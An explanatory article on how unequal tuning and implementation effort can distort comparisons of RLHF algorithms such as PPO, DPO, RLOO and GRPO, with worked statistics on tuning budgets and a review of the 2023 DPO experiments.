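# Unequal implementation effort as a confound in comparisons of RLHF algorithms

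## RLHF algorithms and the parts of a comparison

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training so that its responses are closer to what people prefer. People compare responses, and a training algorithm converts their comparisons into changes in the model's weights. Several algorithms do this, and many papers claim that one of them beats another. The evidence is usually two scores, one for a model trained with each algorithm.

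The scores in a comparison of RLHF algorithms depend on more than the algorithms. For each method, someone also has to write the code, pick the settings, fix the bugs, choose a starting model and decide how to test the result. This work is the method's implementation effort, and the method and the work together form one arm of the comparison. Researchers who propose a new method know it well and have good reason to keep improving it, but they may spend only an afternoon on the baseline, the existing method they compare it with. This difference in effort can make the gap between the scores too large, even if nobody cheats.

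How much effort an arm can absorb depends on how many working parts its algorithm has, so the algorithms come first.

### Demonstrations, preferences and the reward model

A language model reads a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole response is the product:

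$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning such a rule for choosing is a policy. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights.

Training on human data usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants help answering a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite reply with an apology and a new date. A preference pair adds a worse response to the same prompt (tell the professor you were busy) and a label showing which one a person preferred. Comparing responses is quicker than writing them, and one sitting can yield many pairs. Labellers for InstructGPT, an early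 OpenAI model trained this way, ranked four to nine responses at once (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs.

A reward model turns the pairs into a score $r_\phi(x,y)$ for any single response. The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends on the difference of their scores:

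$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. Only score differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

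### The objective

One might now train the policy to score as high as possible. The trouble is that the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from, and a policy that drifts far enough will find odd text with a high score. The standard objective therefore charges for drift:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

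Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Maximising the objective is the same as maximising the average of a shaped reward:

$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

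If the policy makes a response three times as likely as the reference model does, the penalty is $\beta\log 3$, or about 0.11 when $\beta=0.1$.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. The best policy gives the first response 73% of the time with a KL coefficient of $\beta=1$, and more than 99.99% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. Two arms with different values of $\beta$ would therefore produce different policies even if both algorithms worked perfectly.

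The solution cannot be used directly to produce the trained model, because computing $Z(x)$ requires summing over every possible response. The algorithms avoid computing this sum in different ways.

### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and designed it for simulated robots and video games. PPO runs as a loop when it is used to train language models.

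The loop starts with the current policy generating responses to a batch of prompts. The training code stores the probability that the policy assigned to each generated token. A frozen snapshot of this policy is called $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$.

The reward model then gives each finished response a single score. Each token also has a KL penalty, so the reward $r_t$ at token $t$ is $-\beta\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\big)$, with the reward model's score added at the last token. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated before $y_t$.

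A single score for 300 tokens says little about which of them helped. PPO handles this with a critic, a second model that predicts, from a partial response, the reward still to come. Call its prediction $V(s_t)$. An advantage is an estimate of how much better a token turned out than the critic expected, and PPO normally computes it by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

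$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots\qquad\text{where}\quad \delta_t=r_t+\big[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]$$

The general formula also multiplies $\lambda$ and $V(s_{t+1})$ by a discount $\gamma$, but nearly all RLHF work sets $\gamma$ to 1, so it has no effect. Each $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at one token, which is the reward there plus the change in the critic's prediction. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the sum gives to errors at later tokens.

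Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no KL charge, and the critic's forecasts before each token are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The surprises are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\lambda=0$, these are the advantages. With $\lambda=1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the forecast, which gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the critic is badly wrong about the second state and forecasts 0.2 there, the first token's advantage with $\lambda=0$ becomes $-0.3$, and training lowers the probability of a token that began a good response. With $\lambda=1$, that advantage is still 0.5. The drawback of $\lambda=1$ is noise, since each token's advantage then depends on the randomness in everything that came after it. How well a value of $\lambda$ works therefore depends on how accurate the critic is and how long the responses are.

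The last step is the update. For each token let $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$, which is 1 before the first gradient step and moves away from 1 afterwards. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the policy gradient once it is 20% more likely than when it was sampled, and one with a negative advantage stops once it is 20% less likely. The clip does not apply to a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction, so later steps can still correct it. The code takes several gradient steps on the same batch, fits the critic to the returns, then discards the batch and samples a new one.

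Four models sit in memory during all this: policy, reference, reward model and critic.

### DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes most of that machinery with some algebra. Take logarithms in the exact solution above and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The intractable $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

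$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ works as an implicit reward. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so the implicit reward is zero for both responses and the loss is $\log 2$ on every pair. Gradient steps then raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with the largest weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. An engineer can run DPO much like supervised fine-tuning, with two models in memory and no sampling.

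### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

Critic-free methods keep PPO's fresh samples and drop its critic. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, make the case for treating the whole response as a single action, since the reward model scores only whole responses anyway. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, then has a very short gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

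The advantage is $A=R(x,y)-b$, so responses with a shaped reward above $b$ become more likely and those below it less likely. Subtracting $b$ reduces noise without changing the average gradient, as long as $b$ does not depend on the response. A simple choice for $b$ is the mean of all rewards so far in training. The literature calls $b$ a "baseline", but that word also means the method a new algorithm is compared against, so "reward baseline" is clearer.

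REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) draws $K$ responses to each prompt and sets every response against the mean of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to the DeepSeekMath work of the Chinese company DeepSeek, also draws a group of $G$ responses, but divides by the spread of their rewards:

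$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and keeps PPO's clipped ratio. In its standard form, it puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term instead of in the reward.

Up to a constant factor, the two formulas differ only in that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the responses succeed or nearly all fail. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one gets an advantage of 1 under RLOO and 1.73 under GRPO. If they earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, each success gets 0.67 under RLOO and 1 under GRPO.

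These updates need only a number for each response, so researchers also run the same algorithms on verifiable rewards, where the number comes from checking, for example, whether the final answer is correct or the code passes unit tests.

### What a confound is

A confound is a factor, other than the one under study, that differs between the arms of a comparison and independently affects the outcome. If one hospital uses a new drug and also has better nurses, its patients' recovery is not enough to judge how well the drug works.

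Implementation effort can play the part of the nurses. Write $s(m,e)$ for the test score of method $m$ after effort $e$. A team that spends $e_1$ on its new method and $e_0$ on the old one reports a difference that splits in two:

$$s(\text{new},e_1)-s(\text{old},e_0)=\big[s(\text{new},e_1)-s(\text{old},e_1)\big]+\big[s(\text{old},e_1)-s(\text{old},e_0)\big]$$

The first bracket compares the algorithms at equal effort. The second is the performance the old method lost because it received less effort. Repeating both runs with new random seeds gives a more precise estimate of the left side but doesn't show how much of it comes from each bracket.

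The first bracket can also change sign as $e_1$ changes. For example, a method with few settings might win when each side gets a day of tuning but lose when each gets a month. The question of which algorithm is better is therefore incomplete without a specified level of effort, and a practitioner with one day may reasonably care about a different answer than a laboratory with a year.

### Where effort enters

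Effort gets into a comparison of RLHF algorithms in at least six places.

- The search budget is the number of configurations a team tries, a configuration being one full setting of the hyperparameters (the numbers an engineer fixes before training). Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, lists seven for PPO: $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$, $\beta$, the weight of the critic's loss, the passes over each batch, the learning rate and the batch size. Three values of each make 2,187 configurations. For DPO, three values each of $\beta$, learning rate, batch size and number of passes make 81. Twenty runs would cover a quarter of DPO's grid and less than 1% of PPO's, and a larger budget also lifts the best score found by luck alone.
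- Defaults fill in whatever nobody searched. Some are visible in a settings file and others sit in the code. One program averages the loss within each response first, so that a token in a short response counts for more than one in a long response; another pools all the tokens and weights them equally. A default that somebody chose while developing one method may suit the other badly.
- Code correctness is hard to see from outside, because a faulty program often trains without complaint. Among the silent bugs in Lambert's lecture are a reward placed on the last padding position instead of the last generated token, and stale probabilities that hold $\rho_t$ near 1 so that clipping never happens. GRPO has its own trap: if every response in a group earns the same reward, the formula divides zero by zero. More parts mean more places for such mistakes, and PPO has the most.
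- The starting model and data include the quality of the SFT model, the match between that model and the preference pairs, and the size of the reward model. For PPO they also include where the critic starts. Engineers can copy it from the reward model, so that its first forecasts are sensible, or from the SFT model with a random output layer, which is cheaper and makes early training less stable.
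- Checkpoint selection is the choice of which saved version of a model to test. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT model for 16 passes over the data although its validation loss got worse after one, because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. A team that went by validation loss would have put a weaker SFT model in the same comparison. Picking the best of twenty checkpoints for one method and the last checkpoint for the other is a tuning difference under another name.
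- Evaluation prompts and decoding come last. Decoding is the procedure for turning probabilities into text at test time, including the sampling temperature and the maximum length. A length limit that suits one model may cut the other off in mid-answer, and a prompt format familiar to one may be strange to the other.

Researchers can also put effort into the baseline. To make the comparison fair to plain GPT-3, the model they had started from, two of Ouyang and colleagues' team each spent an hour writing introductory text to get it to follow instructions. The team kept the text with the highest reward-model score. They also tested on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, since prompts written for InstructGPT would probably have disadvantaged the older model.

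### Effort and information

Some differences between the arms of a comparison are not confounds, because they are part of the algorithms themselves. DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO and the critic-free methods generate new responses throughout training and get a score for each one. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, point out that PPO can also use prompts for which no preference data exist. Tuning cannot give basic DPO that information, so any advantage PPO gains from it should be credited to the algorithm.

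The extra information PPO gets is the reward model's scores for the policy's current responses, which may be quite unlike the responses in the stored human preference pairs that DPO uses. The reward model is usually trained on those same pairs, so PPO gets no new human judgements.

A workable test for unequal effort is whether more work on the same data could have closed the gap without turning the losing method into a different one. A better learning rate for DPO passes this test, so its absence is unequal effort. Fresh responses with new labels do not pass, because adding them would turn DPO into iterative DPO, a named variant. The test is harder to apply if PPO's reward model was trained on a second preference dataset that was not used for DPO. That is a difference in information, but neither algorithm requires it, and a fair comparison would remove it. Sampling is also a less clear case.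 If RLOO uses four responses per prompt and PPO uses one, then matching the number of prompts gives RLOO four times as many scored responses, while matching the number of responses gives it a quarter as many prompts. Neither choice is wrong, but readers need to know which one the comparison used.

### An invented example

Suppose the learning rate is the only setting that matters for two methods, Old and New. The scores below are made up. Each is the percentage of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model to a fixed opponent.

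| Learning rate | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (library default) | 52 | 49 |
| 0.000003 | 58 | 53 |
| 0.00001 | 47 | 56 |

The team that invented New tries all three rates for New and runs Old at the default. It reports that New wins by 4 points, 56 to 52. A second team, which has worked with Old for years, tries all three rates for Old and runs New at the default. It reports that Old wins by 9 points, 58 to 49. All of these numbers are correct, and anyone who reruns either team's code will get the same result.

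With all three rates tried on both algorithms, Old wins by 2. The first team's lead of 4 therefore consists of $-2$ from the algorithms and $+6$ from tuning that Old never received. The second team's lead of 9 consists of 2 from the algorithms and 7 from tuning.

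## How a larger tuning budget alone can change a ranking

The two teams in the invented example could have tried all three learning rates on both methods, but real search spaces are far too large to try every configuration. A team tries some configurations and reports the score of the best one, so the result depends partly on which ones it happened to try. This alone can make one algorithm score higher than another that is equally good.

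### The best of many draws

A trial here means one training run with one configuration. If a team picks configurations at random from fixed ranges, each trial's score is a random draw from some distribution, and the team reports its highest score.

Suppose Old and New have the same distribution of scores, and New gets $m$ trials while Old gets $n$. Whatever the shape of that distribution, each of the $m+n$ trials is equally likely to have the highest score (ignoring ties). Since $m$ of them belong to New, New wins with probability $m/(m+n)$. With 20 trials against 5, it wins 80% of the time.

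The advantage from extra tuning trials depends on how scores are distributed. If $F(y)$ is the probability that one trial scores at most $y$, then the best of $n$ independent trials scores at most $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected best of 5 trials is 2.3 points above the average trial and the expected best of 20 is 3.7 points above it, so the 15 extra trials add 1.4 points. The first few trials matter most, so a baseline run once at its default settings has the most to gain from a little more work.

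A larger budget can also hide a real difference. Suppose New is 1 point better than Old in every configuration, but New gets 5 trials and Old gets 20. New's expected best score is then 3.3 points above Old's average trial, while Old's expected best is 3.7 points above it, so the worse method wins by 0.4 points on average.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, draw a useful asymmetry from this. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. If the method with the smaller budget wins, more trials could only have increased its lead. (Luck is still possible: with identical distributions, the method with 5 trials beats the one with 20 a fifth of the time.)

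The formula assumes random search. Many engineers instead tune by hand, using each result to choose the next trial, and a skilled one will do better than the formula predicts. This makes effort harder to measure, because ten trials by an expert may achieve as much as fifty by a newcomer.

### Earlier reversals

Other parts of machine learning ran into this problem before RLHF did. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) applied the same automatic tuner to the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 that newer designs had apparently overtaken, and to two of its rivals. In earlier published results for models of similar size on a standard collection of news text, the LSTM had a perplexity of 69.0 and the Recurrent Highway Network, one of the rivals, had 65.4 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). Careful tuning and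 regularisation reversed that ranking, bringing the LSTM to 58.3 and the Recurrent Highway Network to 62.2, gains of about 11 and 3 points. Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason for the unequal gains is that the newer design's inventors had already tuned it more, which they call nearly unavoidable while developing a model.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, tried 100 random configurations of each of seven generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators. No variant consistently beat an early version, and a weak variant with a large tuning budget could beat a strong one with a small budget. But the variants still differed greatly on individual datasets. On photographs of faces, one newer variant had an error score of 30.0 and the early version 55.0, but on handwritten digits the newer variant had 20.3 and the early version 6.8. The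 study is better evidence against a general ranking than for the algorithms being equivalent.

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recalls that SimPLe, a game-playing method, was introduced with the claim that it outperformed the older Rainbow. Another team later tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger.

### Seed luck and real improvement

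A trial can score well because its configuration is good or because the run was lucky. The random seed determines, among other things, the order of the training data and which responses the policy samples. If a team reruns its winning configuration with new seeds, only the benefit of the configuration carries over.

Suppose the earlier standard deviation of 2 points combines configuration effects (standard deviation 1.6) and seed noise (standard deviation 1.2). Variances add, and $1.6^2+1.2^2=2^2$, so configuration effects make up 64% of the variance. With normal distributions, the winner keeps 64% of its lead on average when it is rerun. The best of 20 falls from 3.7 points above the average trial to 2.4, and the best of 5 falls from 2.3 to 1.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.9.

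The remaining 0.9 persists across reruns but doesn't reflect a difference between the algorithms, because Old has equally good configurations that nobody tried. Rerunning the winner on many seeds is good practice, but it therefore removes only part of the advantage of a larger budget.

The amount of luck in the best score from a search varies. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best configurations with new seeds, the original validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, which is a small amount of luck for a search of roughly 1,500 trials. Lucic and colleagues retrained each selected model 50 times and reported the mean, so that a lucky seed could not decide the ranking.

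If a team picks its configuration by the score on the same 500 prompts it later reports, the winner may just happen to suit those prompts. Rerunning it with new seeds doesn't remove this luck, because it will suit the same prompts again. The team can avoid the problem by choosing the configuration on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

### Fragile methods

Scores from reinforcement learning are often far from normally distributed, because some runs work and others collapse. Suppose 10% of the PPO configurations in a search space work and 50% of the DPO configurations do. The chance that $n$ trials include at least one working configuration is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the share that work.

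| Trials for each method | PPO finds a working configuration | DPO finds a working configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% |
| 12 | 72% | more than 99.9% |
| 30 | 96% | more than 99.9% |

Now suppose a working PPO run scores 60, a working DPO run scores 57, and a failed run of either scores 50. With five trials each, the expected best score is 54.1 for PPO and 56.8 for DPO. With 30 trials each, it is 59.6 for PPO and 57.0 for DPO. PPO's expected best score first exceeds DPO's at 12 trials each.

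### Evidence that PPO and GRPO need more tuning than DPO

The shares of 10% and 50% are made up, but a training experiment with tool-using models shows a similar pattern. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on calculation tasks, where it started with a success rate of 20.3%. Offline methods, DPO among them, brought it to 31.8%, and online methods, which included PPO and GRPO, to 43.2%. But GRPO suddenly dropped to 0% at the end of training when the team had not tuned it carefully. A team with only that run would have concluded that GRPO was useless. (Some of the online methods' lead may come from their fresh samples, which are part of the algorithm.)

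Other accounts also describe PPO as difficult, and in one case the difficulty affected the comparison itself. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that PPO was sensitive to its hyperparameters and uncompetitive in preliminary experiments, and therefore includes it in only one setting. The paper's listed search range for PPO is five values of the KL coefficient. If PPO also needs the right learning rate and critic, five trials that vary only the KL coefficient could all fail, so this result fits a weak algorithm and an under-tuned one equally well.

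*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) describes the opposite division of work, in which the baseline got the most careful search. Its team searched widely for a good PPO configuration on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then used that configuration as the starting point for GRPO and for their own new method. A count of trials per method would miss the tuning effort that these two methods inherited from PPO.

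Most of the evidence on GRPO concerns individual settings. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that GRPO's learning curves change noticeably with the upper clipping limit, while those of the paper's own method change little within the ranges tested. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) describes GRPO's stability and final performance as highly sensitive to a large set of hyperparameters. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), PPO with a higher learning rate reached high accuracy sooner but fluctuated more, so which of two learning rates looks better may depend on how long training runs.

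Methods that train directly on preference pairs also need tuning. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives results for CPO, a preference loss with a margin setting $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.15 to 0.20 increased CPO's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 20.9% to 27.1%, and values from 0.20 to 0.40 all gave 26% to 28%. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that the two main settings of SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, are hard to choose.

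The evidence supports the view that PPO and GRPO are easier to get badly wrong than plain DPO, but it doesn't show how much easier. Engineers' accounts of difficulty and sweeps over a single setting are not enough to estimate the shares in the table above. To measure those shares, someone would have to draw random configurations of each method from stated ranges and count the failures.

### Expected validation performance

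If the better method depends on the budget, a comparison should show the score at every budget. Doing this directly would mean repeating the whole search many times. Dodge and colleagues found a way to estimate the curve from a single random search. Suppose a team has run $B$ trials. For each score $v$, let $\hat P(V\le v)$ be the share of those trials that scored at most $v$, and $\hat P(V<v)$ the share that scored less. The expected best score from $n$ trials is then approximately

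$$\hat{\mathbb E}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\,\Big(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the distinct scores observed. The bracket is the estimated probability that the best of $n$ trials scores exactly $v$. Dodge and colleagues call the result expected validation performance, since the scores come from the validation data used for tuning.

Say that four PPO trials score 44, 46, 50 and 60, and four DPO trials score 52, 53, 55 and 56. For $n=2$, the lowest score gets weight $(1/4)^2=1/16$, the next gets $(2/4)^2-(1/4)^2=3/16$, and the last two get $5/16$ and $7/16$. PPO's expected best of two is

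$$\frac{1\cdot44+3\cdot46+5\cdot50+7\cdot60}{16}=53.25$$

and DPO's is 54.88. With $n=4$ the order changes, to 56.58 for PPO and 55.55 for DPO.

Something is slightly off here. The best of the four PPO trials was 60, yet the formula gives 56.58 for a budget of four. The reason is that the formula in effect draws trials with replacement, so it can pick the same mediocre trial several times and miss the best one. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average for any $n$ above 1, unless the scores never vary. They recommend averaging the maximum over all sets of $n$ different trials. With the scores sorted from lowest, $V_{(1)}$, to highest, $V_{(B)}$, this gives

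$$\hat U_n=\sum_{j=n}^{B}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\,V_{(j)}$$

| Budget $n$ | PPO, Dodge | DPO, Dodge | PPO, Tang | DPO, Tang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00 | 54.00 | 50.00 | 54.00 |
| 2 | 53.25 | 54.88 | 54.33 | 55.17 |
| 3 | 55.25 | 55.31 | 57.50 | 55.75 |
| 4 | 56.58 | 55.55 | 60.00 | 56.00 |

At a budget of three, the two formulas give different winners. Tang and colleagues found a similar case in simulations based on real tuning results for two text classifiers. An LSTM was harder to tune than a simpler network but performed better after some tuning. With 25 observed trials, however, the biased formula ranked the simpler network higher at budgets of 20 to 25.

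An unbiased formula can still give very noisy estimates. The 60 in the table comes from one lucky or skilful trial. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew different samples of 25 trials from tuning data for the same two classifiers, and whether the LSTM ever won depended on the sample. This happens because about 97% of single trials score below the median best-of-20 result, so 25 trials contain, on average, fewer than one score that high. Lourie and colleagues therefore put confidence bands around the whole curve. With 48 trials per model, they could show that one language model, DeBERTaV3, beat its predecessor at every budget. Few teams can do 48 RLHF runs per method, and with smaller searches the bands will often be too wide to show which method is better.

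### What counts as equal effort

Equal effort can mean that each method gets the same number of trials, the same amount of compute or the same coverage of its search space. Suppose DPO gets 20 trials and a PPO trial uses four times as much compute as a DPO trial (an invented ratio). This example uses the grids from the previous section, with three values for each of DPO's four settings and PPO's seven, and again assumes that 10% of PPO configurations work.

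| What the comparison equalises | DPO trials | PPO trials | Chance that PPO finds a working configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 20 | 20 | 88% |
| Compute | 20 | 5 | 41% |
| Share of the grid searched | 20 | 540 | nearly 100% |

Trials are easy to count, but giving each method the same number ignores how long each trial takes. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a neural network on sentiment labels. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and the network did better with larger budgets. But a logistic regression trial took 1.56 seconds on a CPU, while a network trial took 39 seconds on a GPU. Plotting accuracy against time instead of trials would change the point at which the network overtakes logistic regression.

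When models differ in size, Lourie and colleagues recommend measuring the tuning budget as the number of trials multiplied by the average compute per trial. This suits anyone with a fixed compute budget, but it also makes the comparison depend on code quality again. Faster software for generating responses reduces the compute each PPO trial needs, so PPO gets more trials from the same budget even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

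Equal coverage comes closest to giving each method the same chance to perform at its best, but it depends on the limits the team sets for the search. Suppose the learning rates that work fill only a third of a factor-of-ten range, measured on a logarithmic scale. Five random trials spread evenly over that range on the same scale find a working value 87% of the time. If the search covers three factors of ten, five trials find one 45% of the time. The team with the narrower range probably learned it from earlier experiments, its own or other people's, and those trials aren't included in the tuning budget. For this reason, Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule can make a comparison fair.

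Equal compute is usually the most relevant of these to a practitioner choosing a method. Coverage matters more when a team is making a claim about what an algorithm can do, and the team should then keep searching until each method's curve has flattened.

### Whether a need for tuning is a defect

One could argue that the effect of tuning budget on rankings is not a confound. If PPO needs 30 trials to do what DPO does in five, that is a property of PPO, and a comparison at five trials correctly reflects it. Lucic and colleagues take this view of their own study. They grant that giving every method the same number of trials favours those with fewer hyperparameters, but consider this fair because practitioners face the same search.

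This is right about one question, but the score at a given budget differs from the best attainable score. A practitioner with one day to spend needs to know the score at that budget. A laboratory with a year can spread the cost of a hundred trials over millions of users, so it cares more about the best attainable score. In the example with fragile methods, the practitioner should use DPO and the laboratory PPO.

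How much the need for tuning should count also depends on whether good settings carry over to new work. If they do, one team can run the search and everyone else can copy the settings. Melis and colleagues found a case where they carried over badly. An LSTM with settings tuned on one text collection had a perplexity of 76.3 on a second collection, compared with 65.9 after tuning on the second. When that happens, each new project has to repeat the search, so the need for tuning should count for more.

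A method's ease of tuning does not justify unequal budgets. A paper that gives New 20 trials and Old one has neither found Old's best attainable score nor compared the two at the same budget. If New's advantage is that it needs little tuning, it should be ahead when both methods get one trial, and the paper has already done most of the runs needed to show this.

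## The 2023 experiments in which DPO matched or beat PPO

In the DPO paper, released on 29 May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues presented ease of tuning as one of the method's advantages. They wrote that DPO needed no significant hyperparameter search and still did as well as existing methods or better. They tested it on three tasks, and the PPO baseline came from a different source in each.

| Task | Starting model | Source of the PPO arm | Reported search for PPO | Reported search for DPO |
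|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (IMDb) | GPT-2 large | The team's own modified code, plus a library version | Four KL targets, and further tuning of unstated extent | Four values of $\beta$ |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | trlX, an open-source training library | None | None ($\beta=0.5$) |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue (Anthropic HH) | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Another group's released model, then a stand-in | Prompts and sampling temperatures for the released model | None ($\beta=0.1$) |

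### Film-review sentiment

In the first task, a model had to continue a film review in a positive tone from its first two to eight tokens. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the team could measure success directly. Their SFT model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. Ranking these with the classifier gave six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 pairs with no human noise in the labels. The data were very favourable for DPO because its reference model had written every response.

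The team ran three versions of PPO. One used a reward model trained on the same pairs. The other two, called PPO-GT for "ground truth", used the classifier's score as the reward. One PPO-GT version kept the default settings of TRL, Hugging Face's training library. The other used the team's modified code, which normalised the rewards and took 1,024 samples per PPO step. The team tuned this code further and used the same changes for PPO with the learned reward.

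Each run allowed a different amount of drift from the reference model. The team set PPO's KL target to 3, 6, 9 or 12 and DPO's $\beta$ to 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5. The whole sweep had 22 runs, including some for two simpler fine-tuning methods. If each of the three PPO versions had four runs, PPO had 12 in total, compared with four for DPO.

Every 100 training steps, the team measured each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with PPO-GT.

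That last result says something quite specific about PPO. Let $\pi^*$ be the exact solution of the RLHF objective for some $\beta$, with divergence $k$, and let $\pi$ be any other policy with the same divergence. Since $\pi^*$ maximises the objective,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\beta k\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r]-\beta k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E_{\pi}[r]\le\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r]$$

No policy can therefore lie above the curve of exact solutions. If DPO's curve was above PPO-GT's, PPO-GT must have been below the curve of exact solutions, which means it had failed to solve its optimisation problem even though it was training on the true reward. The cause could be PPO itself or its learning rate, batch size or code, and the plot doesn't show which.

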